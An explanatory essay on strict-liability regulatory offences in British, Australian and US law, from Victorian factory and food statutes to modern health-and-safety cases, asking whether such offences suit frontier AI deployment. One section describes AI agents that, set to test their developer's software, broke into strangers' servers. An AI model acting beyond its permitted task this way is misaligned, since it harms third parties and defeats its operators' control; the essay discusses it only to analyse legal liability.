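# Regulatory strict-liability offences as a model for duties on frontier AI deployment

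## What is a strict-liability regulatory offence?

A strict-liability regulatory offence is a crime that a person or company can commit without meaning to and without knowing it. Legislatures create such offences to enforce the rules of an activity, such as selling food, running a factory or disposing of waste. The prosecution must prove that the accused did the forbidden thing, but for at least one part of it, need not prove what the accused knew or intended. Common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, have used these offences since the nineteenth century. Courts in England and Wales convicted companies and other organisations more than 5,000 times in the year to September 2020, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), a paper from the Law Commission, the official law-reform body. Many of those convictions were for strict or absolute offences, such as breaches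 of environmental or trading rules.

The word "regulatory" describes the setting in which an offence applies. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) defines a regulatory context as one in which the law has given a department or agency the task of developing and enforcing standards in a specialised activity. Rules on how pharmacists store and record drugs fit this definition because they bind people who already share a licensed trade, whereas the ban on street dealing falls outside it because dealers form no such group until they break the law. Richard Macrory, a law professor who reviewed British regulatory penalties in 2006, found that some regulatory offences imposed strict liability, some allowed a defence of reasonable precautions and some required knowledge or intent. He also found that the reason for these differences was not always clear.

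### The same carton of milk under five standards

Lawyers divide a crime into a conduct element (actus reus) and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). The conduct element is the act, omission or event that the offence forbids, together with any circumstances or consequences that the statute adds. It need not include harm. For example, the Law Commission points out that breach of a British health and safety duty is an offence whether or not anyone gets hurt.

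In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper sells a carton of milk that carries dangerous bacteria, and nobody in the shop knows. A statute makes it an offence to sell unsafe food. The conduct element has an act (the sale) and a circumstance (the milk is unsafe). The shopkeeper plainly meant to sell the milk, so the outcome depends on which standard of fault the statute attaches to the circumstance.

If the offence requires intention or knowledge, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the shopkeeper knew the milk was bad. She did not know, so she is acquitted. The outcome would be different if a recall notice had been lying open on her desk. It might also be different if she had chosen to leave the notice sealed in its envelope because she believed she knew what it said, since English courts generally treat such "wilful blindness" as knowledge.

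Recklessness requires less. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, a person is reckless if she is aware of a substantial risk and taking it is unjustifiable in the circumstances she knows. The shopkeeper would be reckless if the refrigerator alarm had rung in the night and she had realised that the milk might have spoiled but put it on the shelf anyway. If she had slept through the alarm, she would not be reckless, because she herself must have been aware of the risk.

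Under a negligence standard, the shopkeeper's awareness no longer matters, and the court compares her conduct with that of a reasonable shopkeeper. Even if she never checked the refrigerator's temperature, the prosecutor may still have a lot to prove. The Australian test, set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *5.5 Negligence*, requires "such a great falling short" of reasonable care, and so high a risk, that the conduct merits criminal punishment. Missing one check on a cool day would be unlikely to meet this test.

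Under British food law, by contrast, the prosecutor has to prove only the sale and the state of the milk. The shopkeeper then has a defence under section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* if she proves that she "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence, whether by herself or by someone under her control. This is strict liability with a due-diligence defence. Her evidence will include temperature logs, delivery records and perhaps the dairy's test certificates. A shopkeeper who kept her milk just as cold but wrote nothing down will find the defence harder to prove, even though her milk was no more dangerous.

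Negligence and due diligence depend on similar facts, but they differ in how much care the law requires and who bears the burden of proof. If the evidence about the shopkeeper's care is evenly balanced, the court acquits her where the prosecutor must prove negligence but convicts her where she must prove diligence on the balance of probabilities. Because this reverse burden allows a court to convict despite a reasonable doubt about guilt, the Parliament of Australia's *Guidance Note 2* treats it as a limit on the presumption of innocence. Some statutes use a milder "evidential" burden, under which the accused need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue and the prosecutor must then disprove the defence.

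Under absolute liability, the shopkeeper is convicted however good her records are. The encyclopedia article *Strict Liability* describes industrial-age statutes under which a seller of diluted milk was guilty even if he had no way to detect the dilution and had taken every possible precaution. Evidence of care could at most reduce the sentence. The Attorney-General's Department's *Division 6 Cases where fault elements are not required* calls the term "absolute liability" a "misnomer", because in Australian federal law it rules out only the defence of reasonable mistake, and other general defences, such as duress, still apply.

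The labels vary between countries, which causes much confusion. In the Australian code, a "strict" offence allows a defence of reasonable mistake of fact, and the Attorney-General's Department says that the code implicitly rejects the idea of strict liability as a form of negligence. Other lawyers call an offence "strict" if it requires no mens rea for some part of the conduct element, whatever defence remains. This sense is more useful for comparing countries. The words "some part" matter because few Australian federal offences dispense with fault altogether. Far more work like the milk offence, in which the seller must mean to sell and strictness applies only to the condition of what she sold.

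### Offence, tort, civil penalty and licence

Strict liability also exists outside the criminal law, and one bad carton could lead to four different proceedings. Much of the debate about "strict liability for AI" concerns compensation.

The local council could prosecute the shop. Councils and the Food Standards Agency enforce British food law, and individuals convicted in the Crown Court face up to two years in prison, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A customer who fell ill could sue in tort, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause. In many countries she could win against the dairy by proving that the milk was defective and made her ill, without proving carelessness. In some legal systems a regulator could seek a civil penalty, a fine without a conviction. If the shop or the dairy needed a licence to trade, the licensing authority could enforce the licence's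 conditions.

| | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What follows | Can insurance cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability offence | A public prosecutor or regulator | The conduct element, beyond reasonable doubt; the accused may then have to prove reasonable care | A conviction and usually a fine; prison under some statutes | Generally not the fine, though the law is less settled where the offender was blameless; often the legal costs |
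| Strict liability in tort | The injured person | The harm, its cause and the facts that bring the strict rule into play, on the balance of probabilities | Damages, paid to the injured person | Usually yes; some laws make cover compulsory |
| Civil penalty | A regulator | The breach, usually on the balance of probabilities and often without intent | A payment to the state, sometimes a ban; no conviction and no prison | It depends on the regime; Britain's financial regulator forbids firms to insure against its fines |
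| Licence condition | The licensing authority | The breach, to whatever standard the licensing law sets | Tighter conditions, suspension or loss of the licence | No policy restores the licence, but some cover lost profits |

These categories overlap. Breach of a licence condition may be an offence, and in Australia a court can revoke a licence as a civil penalty, as the Parliament of Australia's *Overview of the current penalty framework* explains. The civil and criminal standards of proof also differ less than they appear to in the table. Australian courts expect stronger evidence for serious civil allegations, and the country's corporate regulator told a Parliament of Australia inquiry that this narrows the difference in practice.

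A civil penalty can also apply without proof of intent, so a legislature can impose strict liability without using the criminal law. Prosecution adds a conviction, which carries a stigma and can, for example, bar an individual from becoming a company director. A conviction also costs more to obtain than a civil penalty. The British workplace-safety and environmental regulators told Macrory that many cases took most of a year from discovery of the offence to prosecution. The Law Commission concluded in 2010 that relying on the criminal law as the main deterrent in regulated fields may prove "expensive, uncertain and ineffective".

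### How a company comes to be guilty

If the seller is a supermarket chain, the accused is a company, which has no state of mind. This hardly matters for many regulatory offences. Where a statute places a duty on the company itself, failing to perform it is the company's own failure, and the court need not look for a guilty employee. Many of the earliest English convictions of companies were for breaches of duties that the law imposed on railway operators.

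A court may hold an employer vicariously liable for a forbidden act that an employee did at work. In Harrow London Borough Council v Shah, the owners of a newsagent's were guilty of selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16, although an assistant had made the sale while they were out. Vicarious and strict liability often occur together, but they are separate. If a court convicts a bar's owner because a barman served a minor, the owner's liability is vicarious. It is also strict if the barman was honestly mistaken about the customer's age, but not if he knew the customer was a minor, because he then had mens rea.

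Offences that require fault are much harder to pin on a large company. English courts look for a person senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will". The leading case, Tesco v Nattrass, concerned washing powder that a store advertised at a reduced price when it had only full-price packs left. The store manager should have caught the mistake. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manager was not Tesco's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's failure, and the company could rely on a due-diligence defence. The rule favours size. A shopkeeper who works alone is always her own directing mind, while a chain can have hundreds of managers who are not. In 2018 a judge dismissed fraud charges against Barclays even though the alleged wrongdoers included its chief executive, because the board had not handed over full authority for the deals in question. (The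 four executives who stood trial were later acquitted.)

Parliament has since widened the rule. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation is guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that good compliance procedures are no defence. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty through any employee, not only a senior manager, who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

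### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They deploy a model when they release it to customers or use it inside the company. Many models now work as agents, which means they are given a goal and take a long series of actions on computers with little supervision.

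Suppose a developer sets an agent to test the security of its own software, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server instead, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. To convict a person of this under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the prosecution would have to prove that he meant to gain access and knew he had no permission. The agent is not a legal person, so no court can try it, and the engineer who started the test did not know that it would attack anyone else. The company's guilt depends on finding a human being with the required state of mind. Section 250 does not remove that need, because it requires a senior manager, defined as an individual, to have committed the offence. The agent may therefore do what the Act forbids without any person or company being guilty of the offence.

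A strict-liability offence would avoid this difficulty, as food law does. A statute could, for example, make it a crime to deploy an AI system that gains unauthorised access to a computer. The prosecutor would have to prove the deployment and the intrusion, which would be enough for a conviction if the offence were absolute. If the statute allowed a due-diligence defence, the developer could avoid conviction by showing that it took all reasonable precautions, using test results and monitoring logs that it mostly holds itself. A shopkeeper knows how cold milk should be, but developers and courts agree much less about which precautions keep an AI agent within its permitted limits. A company that is unsure which precautions will protect the public may still have a fair idea of which will help its defence in court. Would offences modelled on those for factories and food make frontier AI developers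 deploy their systems more safely, or would they mainly produce defensive paperwork?

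## Why did factory law stop asking whether the owner knew?

British factory law began with children's working hours. The *Factories Act 1833* covered textile mills powered by steam or water. Nobody under 18 could work there at night, or for more than 12 hours a day or 69 a week. Mill owners could not employ children under nine, except in silk mills. Once the Act had taken full effect, children under 13 could work no more than nine hours a day or 48 a week. Four inspectors enforced these limits. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, and they could try the owner themselves and fine him.

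An employer who broke the rules, whether in person or through his workers, faced a fine of between £1 and £20. The prosecutor did not have to prove that the employer knew about the breach, but if it had happened without his "personal Consent, Concurrence, or Knowledge", the court could convict the agent or workman responsible instead of him. If the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent, the court could reduce the fine below £1 or discharge the accused.

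These escapes suited owners well, because few of them dealt with the children directly. Overlookers ran the floor, and in many cotton mills the adult spinners hired and paid their own child assistants. An owner could often truthfully say he had not known a child's hours, especially if he supervised little. The 1833 Act closed this gap in one situation. If a child was still in a room with machinery after the permitted hours, the owner was liable as if the child had been working, without proof that it had.

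Many employers evaded the Act, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, and in 1844 Parliament passed a stricter one. It cut children's working day to six and a half hours, extended the 12-hour limit to women and made it a crime to leave dangerous machinery unfenced. It also stopped excusing offences that were neither wilful nor grossly negligent. The occupier, meaning the person or firm running the factory, became liable by default. He could shift liability only by bringing the actual offender to court and proving his own diligence.

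Factory law most likely dropped the question of the owner's knowledge because inspectors could rarely prove it. The *Factories Act 1844* took away their power to act as magistrates, so they had to win their cases before local magistrates, among whom manufacturers often had friends. An inspector could prove that a shaft had no cover much more easily than he could prove what the owner had known. Parliament still made liability depend on fault when it chose to. Under the *Workshop Regulation Act 1867*, an occupier who employed a child unlawfully was fined whatever his state of mind, but a parent who profited from the child's work was liable only if there had been consent, connivance or wilful default.

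The occupier's method of shifting blame lasted for more than a century. To use it under section 161 of the Factories Act 1961, he had to give the prosecution three days' notice, bring the alleged offender to court and prove both that this person had caused the breach and that he himself had used all due diligence. A University of Kent team examined the defence in a 1969 study, which forms the body of the Law Commission's *Codification of the Criminal Law*. They pointed out that being blameless did not help an occupier unless somebody else was guilty. They also noted that Wright v Ford Motor Co (1967) had softened this requirement. Ford escaped conviction by showing that some unauthorised employee must have removed a machine's guard, although nobody could say which one.

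### Why inspectors rarely prosecuted

An offence that needs no proof of fault gives an inspector a case against almost everyone. The early inspectors did not bring most of those cases. For example, they accepted the owners' view that an overhead shaft more than seven feet above the floor needed no fence, although the 1844 Act contained no such exception. These shafts carried power through the mill, and one that caught a strap or a sleeve could drag a worker up and round with it. Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* blamed the inspectors' leniency for deaths and injuries. Another of its articles quoted the manager of a large factory, who thought that "all these shafts can and ought to be fenced" (both articles are on Dickens Journals Online).

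In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would enforce the fencing duty in full. The owners resisted, and the meaning of "securely fenced" went to the Court of Queen's Bench. Hansard's *Factories Bill* records that in 1856 the sponsor of a bill complained to the House of Commons that owners could take disputes about other machines to arbitration but not disputes about shafts. Parliament then narrowed the duty to the gearing that women, young people and children were liable to touch.

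The sociologist W. G. Carson offered an influential explanation of such leniency in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979). The first inspectors found breaches everywhere, including in the mills of respectable men. Prosecuting every breach would have branded much of a powerful class as criminal, so inspectors came to treat breaches as an ordinary part of running a mill. They gave warnings and prosecuted only owners they thought wilful or persistent. On Carson's account, strict liability and leniency developed together. The law no longer required proof of a guilty mind, but inspectors looked for one before they went to court, and the public came to see factory offences as less than real crime.

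Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied in *The Administration of Safety* (1980) and related work that a shortage of money and staff could explain the same pattern. Four inspectors had about 3,000 textile factories to cover, and a prosecution meant travel, witnesses and time in court, often for a small fine. An inspector seeking the most compliance from a fixed budget would have visited many mills, warned their owners and prosecuted only when warnings failed, whatever he thought of mill owners. Cawood's *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (2020) also takes a favourable view of the inspectors, especially Leonard Horner, whom it credits with helping to build an ethic of public service.

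Both explanations predict few prosecutions, so the number of cases doesn't show which is right. The inspectors' reasons for choosing cases are better evidence, and the Kent team read some of these in the files of about 50 firms. The files came from only two of the inspectorate's 101 districts and were written more than a century too late to establish what the Victorians thought. But prosecutions were still rare. An earlier survey by Carson found 3,800 recorded breaches on 687 occasions, and inspectors prosecuted on only 10 of those occasions.

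Some of the team's findings support Bartrip and Fenn. Inspectors seldom used their power to seek court orders for repairs, because they thought the hours in court would achieve more elsewhere. Other findings fit Carson better. Neither inspectors nor employers regarded most breaches as crimes in any ordinary sense, and inspectors felt that stricter prosecution would spoil their role as friendly advisers. In one case a public corporation had neglected its duties for years, and at least 30 of its employees were waiting to see whether the inspectorate was as powerless as they suspected. The inspectorate decided against prosecution, apparently because it disliked the image of one public authority pursuing another, although strong informal pressure eventually worked. I think both accounts are partly right. The cost of prosecution probably explains why inspectors prosecuted so few firms, while Carson's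 account better explains which firms they chose.

The files also show that inspectors usually considered fault before they prosecuted, which led the Kent team to think that the law could to some extent do without strict liability. But the inspectors judged a firm on its whole record, including earlier warnings and its willingness to improve, so a defence of "no negligence on this occasion" would not have matched their practice. Strict liability also made their threats of prosecution credible. In 1968 they brought 2,521 charges against 937 firms, and 2,371 ended in conviction.

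### The grinding wheel in John Summers v Frost

Inspectors could in practice soften the duty to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but judges read it literally. Mr Frost, a fitter at a steelworks, was grinding a piece of metal on a power-driven wheel when his thumb touched the wheel. A hood covered the wheel except for a gap where the metal was held against it. Frost sued his employer for breach of the fencing duty. The company argued that nobody could use the wheel without that gap.

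In John Summers & Sons v Frost (1955), the House of Lords held that the duty to fence dangerous machinery was absolute, so if a securely fenced grinding wheel was useless, the law in effect forbade the wheel. Lord Goddard had earlier said that the same duty did not require fencing "only so far as will leave it commercially or mechanically useful". Courts still had some room for judgement in applying the word "dangerous", since a part counted as dangerous only if it was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury.

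Frost's claim was for compensation, but the same words defined the crime. When judges read them generously so that an injured man could recover damages, they also made every firm with a grinding wheel an offender. The government could relax the duty by making special regulations, as it did for circular saws in 1922 and abrasive wheels in 1970. Where no regulations existed, the inspectorate sometimes agreed with an industry not to enforce the duty strictly as long as the machines were reasonably safe. So even under an absolute duty, someone still had to decide how much risk was acceptable from a useful but dangerous machine. Officials made that decision instead of the courts, sometimes informally.

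### The Robens Report and the 1974 Act

By 1970 factory law had grown into a large collection of separate statutes and detailed regulations, which Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, calls "fragmented and piecemeal". The government appointed a committee to review it under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who chaired the National Coal Board. In its 1972 report, the committee complained that there was "too much law". It argued that long lists of rules went out of date and encouraged people to think of safety as the inspector's business, when the firms and workers who created the risks were best placed to control them.

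The inspectorate's own surveys in the 1960s provided some evidence for this. They found a clear breach of the law in only 16% of reported factory accidents. In at least half of the cases surveyed, no reasonably practicable precaution would have prevented the accident or reduced the injury. Detailed rules could still help with particular machines. Accidents on power presses fell from about 500 in 1964 to fewer than 250 in 1967, after new regulations required trained setters and a safety certificate on each press. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but injuries did fall after the paperwork was required.

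The Robens committee was also sceptical of prosecution. It thought prosecution was slow, poorly suited to most breaches and less useful than an order to fix the danger. It wanted inspectors to issue such orders themselves and to reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. Its doubts partly reflected the weak penalties of the time. The maximum fine for a dangerous breach was £300 and the average in 1967 was £33 per offence, so the failure of these fines to change behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of larger ones.

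Parliament adopted much of this in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, but it kept strict-liability offences at the centre. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires it, with the same qualification, to run its business without exposing other people to health or safety risks. Section 6 requires those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it as necessary, and give users adequate safety information, including later warnings of serious risks.

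If a duty extends only to what is "reasonably practicable", Edwards v National Coal Board (1949) allows an employer to leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A duty to do what is "practicable" is stricter, because it covers whatever current technology allows, regardless of expense. Under the Edwards test, Frost's employer could at least have argued that closing the last gap in the hood was not required, because it would have made the wheel unusable.

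Section 33 makes it a crime to breach these duties or to disobey an inspector's notice. Under section 40, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. An employer can no longer avoid conviction simply by showing that an employee was at fault. Section 36 allows prosecutors to charge another person whose fault caused the offence, but the employer still needs its own defence.

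### What each side must prove

R v Associated Octel (1996) shows how far section 3 extends. While part of Octel's chemical plant was shut down for annual maintenance, a contractor's employee was repairing the lining of a tank by the light of an electric bulb. He was using acetone, a highly flammable solvent, from an open bucket. The bulb broke, the vapour caught fire and he was severely burned. Octel argued that the contractor had chosen how to do the work and that Octel had no right to control it.

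The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction. The prosecution had to prove that the repair was part of Octel's own undertaking and that it exposed someone to risk, but not that Octel controlled the contractor's methods. The jury could find that the repair was part of Octel's undertaking because it took place in Octel's plant, as part of its maintenance programme and under its system of work permits. Octel then had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk. Control mattered at this stage, since a firm that hires a competent specialist may sometimes reasonably leave the precautions to the specialist. Lord Hoffmann added that a company's undertaking does not ordinarily include the work of a garage that repairs its sales manager's car.

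R v Chargot (2008) settled how much detail the prosecution must prove. Shaun Riley, an employee of Chargot Ltd, died when the dumper truck he was driving on a farm tipped over and buried him under its load. Nobody saw the accident, and the prosecution could not establish exactly why the truck had overturned. It charged Chargot under section 2, the main contractor under section 3 and a director, George Ruttle, under section 37.

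The companies argued that the prosecution should have to identify what they had done wrong. The House of Lords disagreed, because sections 2 and 3 require the employer to achieve a result. The prosecution had to prove that the employer owed the duty and that its work had exposed someone to a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against. Riley's death was strong evidence of such a risk. The prosecution had to give fair notice of its case, but it did not have to prove a particular failing. The companies then had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they could not reasonably have done more. An employer in that position needs evidence of its training, supervision and planning, even when nobody knows which of them failed.

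Directors have more protection than companies. Under section 37, the prosecution must prove the company's offence and then prove that it happened with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. Consent and connivance require knowledge, but a director who neglected to look into an obvious danger can be guilty without having known of it. The Lords upheld the convictions of Ruttle and the companies.

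### Penalties and prosecutions today

Crown Courts can now impose unlimited fines for breaches of these duties and imprison individuals for up to two years. The 2016 sentencing guideline bases a company's fine on its turnover, its culpability and the risk it created. Fines for large companies under it range up to £10 million, and courts can exceed that for very large ones.

Penalties were once far smaller. In 1902 an MP raised a case in which Manchester magistrates had fined a firm five shillings after an unfenced shaft caught a 13-year-old boy by his apron and broke his arm (Hansard, 1902). The inspector said that such a small fine would make it harder for him to get machinery fenced. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2026), the regulator that the 1974 Act created, reports that magistrates at Great Yarmouth fined a company £20,000 on 20 November 2026 after a worker was hurt clearing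 a blockage while the machine's cutters were running and exposed.

HSE brings fewer cases than it did a decade ago. Its convictions fell from 672 in 2015/16 to 361 in 2018/19, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*. HSE suggested that defence lawyers were contesting more cases and that many of its inspectors were new. The British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* reports that HSE completed 216 prosecutions in 2022/23. The number has since recovered slightly, to 250 over the twelve months that HSE reported at its July 2026 annual meeting, with an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). That is roughly £157,000 per conviction, compared with an average fine in 1967 of £33, which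 would be worth several hundred pounds today.

Most enforcement still happens outside the courts. In 2024/25 the Health and Safety Executive completed 246 prosecutions but issued more than 4,400 notices, about 3,200 requiring improvements and 1,200 prohibiting dangerous work. A firm that ignores a notice commits an offence, whereas the warning letters inspectors used to send had no legal force of their own.

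## Why can a food or drug seller be convicted without knowing of the fault?

Sellers of goods lost the excuse of ignorance at about the same time as factory occupiers, and the first leading case was about tax. In R v Woodrow (1846), which the Australian Law Reform Commission calls a landmark, a dealer unknowingly stocked adulterated tobacco that he had bought as genuine. Tobacco was heavily taxed, so anyone who bulked it out with a cheaper substance could sell more for the same tax. The statute (excerpted on vLex) covered any retailer who possessed adulterated tobacco.

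Baron Parke, one of the judges, held the tobacco dealer guilty even if only a "nice" (very precise) "chemical analysis" could have revealed the adulteration. He accepted that an innocent man might suffer, but thought that revenue officers could seldom prove what a dealer knew, whereas a dealer could examine his tobacco or ask the supplier for a warranty. Legislators soon applied similar reasoning to food, where the main victim was the customer rather than the Treasury.

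### How "knowingly" left the food statutes

Britain's first general law on adulterated food, an Act of 1860, punished anyone who sold food knowing that it contained something injurious to health. It also penalised selling adulterated food as pure, without mentioning knowledge, which may explain why the legal scholar Richard Singer regards the Act as one of the first moves towards strict liability. The Act disappointed its promoters. The need to prove knowledge was one weakness, and another was that the Act left the appointment of analysts optional, as the Duke of Richmond told the House of Lords in 1875, according to Hansard. Without a chemist's report, an inspector could hardly prove that food was adulterated.

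Parliament rewrote the adulteration law in 1872. In Fitzpatrick v Kelly (1873), the judges held that a butter seller could be convicted without proof that he knew his butter was adulterated. Traders complained of hardship, and the government's 1875 bill restored a requirement of guilty knowledge, both for mixing harmful substances into food and for selling that food.

Hansard records that on 19 April 1875 Dr Cameron, an MP from Glasgow, moved to strike out "knowingly", arguing that nobody could prove what a seller knew. Another member, Mr Sullivan, said that the word had obstructed the law in Dublin for years. The city analyst repeatedly took sweet sellers to court, the sellers blamed the manufacturers, and "the children continued for some years to be poisoned". W. E. Forster asked how a village shopkeeper could know whether a wholesaler's goods were pure, and thought it unreasonable to fine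 him £50 for not knowing. Mr Mundella warned that magistrates would refuse to convict if the law was too strict, and Cameron replied that they would be unable to convict if it was too lax.

The Commons removed "knowingly" from the offence of mixing, since a man who stirs something into food can be presumed to know he has done so, but kept the word for selling. In the Lords, the Earl of Morley attacked it again. According to Hansard, he argued that druggists, at least, were perfectly able to judge the quality of their own goods. The Lords eventually removed the word from the selling offences too and, according to Hansard's entry for 22 July, added a new clause to protect honest sellers. A seller could still escape conviction by pleading ignorance, but he now had to satisfy the court that he had not known of the adulteration and could not "with reasonable diligence" have found out. This was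 an early due-diligence defence, more than a century before the one in the Food Safety Act 1990.

The clause became section 5 of the *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875*. It applied to only part of the Act, whose main offences treated the accused's state of mind in different ways.

| Section | What it forbade | What the accused's state of mind had to be | Maximum fine, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
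| 3 and 4 | Mixing a harmful ingredient into food, or one that spoils a drug | He intended someone to sell it in that state | £50 |
| 3 and 4, with 5 | Selling such food or drugs | The prosecutor had nothing to prove; the seller could prove ignorance and diligence | £50 |
| 6 | Selling food or drugs not of the "nature, substance, and quality" the buyer asked for | None, and section 5 did not apply | £20 |
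| 27 | Giving a false written warranty | Not stated; a court later required guilty knowledge | £20 |

A grocer who sold poisoned sweets could therefore plead that he had been careful, but one who sold watered milk could not, even though the milk might have hurt nobody. The penalties probably explain the difference. Section 6 never carried more than a fine, while a second conviction under section 3 or 4 could mean six months in prison with hard labour, and several MPs thought such an offence should require some guilt.

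In *Betts v Armstead* (1888), a seller charged under section 6 argued that he had not known that his goods fell short. The court held that knowledge was irrelevant. The Act strongly supports this reading, because Parliament provided a defence of ignorance for sections 3 and 4 but not for section 6. Section 6 also applied to employees. In *Hotchin v Hindmarsh* (1891), the local foreman of a dairy company argued that the prosecutor should have charged his employers for the watered milk he supplied. The court upheld his conviction because he had made the sale.

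### The written warranty

A shopkeeper charged under section 6 had one defence, in section 25. The court discharged him if he proved that he had bought the goods as the same in nature, substance and quality as his customer demanded, with a written warranty to that effect, that he had no reason to doubt it, and that he had sold the goods in the state he bought them. A shopkeeper without a warranty was convicted, but under section 28 he could sue his supplier for the fine and his legal costs if he had bought and resold the goods innocently.

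The aim was to prosecute whoever further up the supply chain had caused the fault. When the Commons debated the clause, Hansard reports, the minister in charge insisted that the retailer should answer for the goods unless he could show that somebody else was guilty. But the Act did not ensure that somebody else would be guilty. In *Derbyshire v Houliston* (1897), a supplier had given a false warranty without knowing or having reason to believe that it was false, and the court held that he could not be convicted under section 27. Since the warranty protected the retailer in such a case, nobody could be convicted for the bad food. Parliament responded with an Act of 1899, which required a supplier who gave a false warranty to prove that he had reason to believe it was true.

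In 1910 an inspector in Fulham, in west London, bought samples from two retailers who had the same wholesaler and identical warranties. The analyst found exactly the same amount of adulteration in both. The Fulham Medical Officer of Health's annual report for 1910 records that the authority then summonsed the wholesaler for giving a false warranty, which is how the system should have worked. The West Ham Medical Officer of Health thought that the warranty defence in section 25 gave "ample protection for the careful retailer". Hackney council was worried enough about warranties to have its Public Health Department report in 1915 on how they affected enforcement.

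The value of a milk warranty to the public depended on what the supplier did before signing it. After the 1897 decision, a supplier who did not know of a fault could escape liability, so he had little reason to test anything and some reason not to. Once he had to prove that he reasonably believed the warranty was true, the supplier, who was best placed to check, had more reason to do so.

### Could the seller really have known?

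Massachusetts went through the same argument a decade before Britain, and more quickly. Its 1863 milk law required proof that the seller knew of the adulteration, but the legislature replaced it the next year with a law that did not. In *Commonwealth v. Farren* (1864), Farren appealed his conviction for selling watered milk because the prosecution had not proved that he knew it was watered. The state's highest court answered that the legislature had evidently found such proof impracticable in most cases and thought it reasonable for sellers to take the risk. Although the indictment accused Farren of selling the milk "knowingly", the court in effect allowed prosecutors to ignore that word.

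The difficulty of proof is the best documented of the reasons that legislators and judges gave, but it justifies less than they thought. It is a good reason to stop making the prosecutor prove knowledge, and section 5 did that while still letting a careful seller go free. Convicting the careful seller as well requires a further reason, such as a belief that he could always have done more. That was plausible for a druggist who mixed his own medicines, but much less so for Forster's village shopkeeper, who had no laboratory, although he could choose his wholesaler and demand a warranty. His customers could do even less, because they could not see alum in bread or water in milk and often had nowhere else to shop.

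### Balint and the narcotics sellers

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *United States v. Balint* (1922). A 1914 federal statute allowed sales of opium and coca products only on an official order form. Prosecutors accused Balint and others of selling both without the form, but did not allege that the defendants knew what the substances were. The defendants argued that this omission made the charge invalid, and the trial court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. The case had not yet gone to trial, so nobody had established whether the defendants actually knew what the substances were.

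Chief Justice Taft conceded that the common law had normally required guilty knowledge for every crime, even where a statute did not mention it. But he said that courts had relaxed this rule for statutes whose purpose it would obstruct. His examples included tax collection, for which he cited Woodrow, and the sale of diseased food or poison, where punishing the ignorant seller might "stimulate proper care". The answer therefore depended on what Congress had intended. Taft concluded that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers. He added that it had doubtless considered the seller's opportunity to find out the facts and the difficulty of proving knowledge.

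The Balint opinion cites no debate in which Congress weighed this choice. Taft inferred it from the statute's purpose, so Balint is weaker evidence of a deliberate legislative decision than the British Act of 1875, where both Houses argued about a single word for months. The narcotics law also carried a heavier penalty, up to five years in prison, compared with a £20 fine under section 6 of the British Act.

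### Dotterweich: from the company to its president

The defendants in Balint were accused of making the sales themselves. Twenty-one years later, the Court had to decide whether a company's manager could be guilty of a shipment he had taken no part in. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The trial judge fined him $500 on each count and put him on probation for 60 days.

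A federal appeals court overturned the conviction because of a clause much like the British warranty defence. Under the 1938 Act, a dealer escaped the penalties if he had received the goods in good faith with a signed guaranty from his supplier. The appeals court thought that only the business would obtain such a guaranty, so Congress could hardly have meant to punish employees for lacking one.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that modern industry had left consumers largely unable to protect themselves, so the statute put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". A company can act only through people. If only the company could be punished, Frankfurter argued, fines would become what a congressional committee had called a "license fee"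 for illegitimate business. The offence therefore extended to everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction. He refused to define that class, calling the attempt "mischievous futility", and said the public would have to trust prosecutors' good sense, judges' guidance and juries' verdicts.

Justice Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, replied that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments or took part in them. The statute punished "any person" who broke it and did not mention corporate officers. Congress had named officers explicitly when it wanted to, as in antitrust law. Drafts of the 1938 Act had included a clause on directors, officers and agents, but Congress deleted it before passing the bill.

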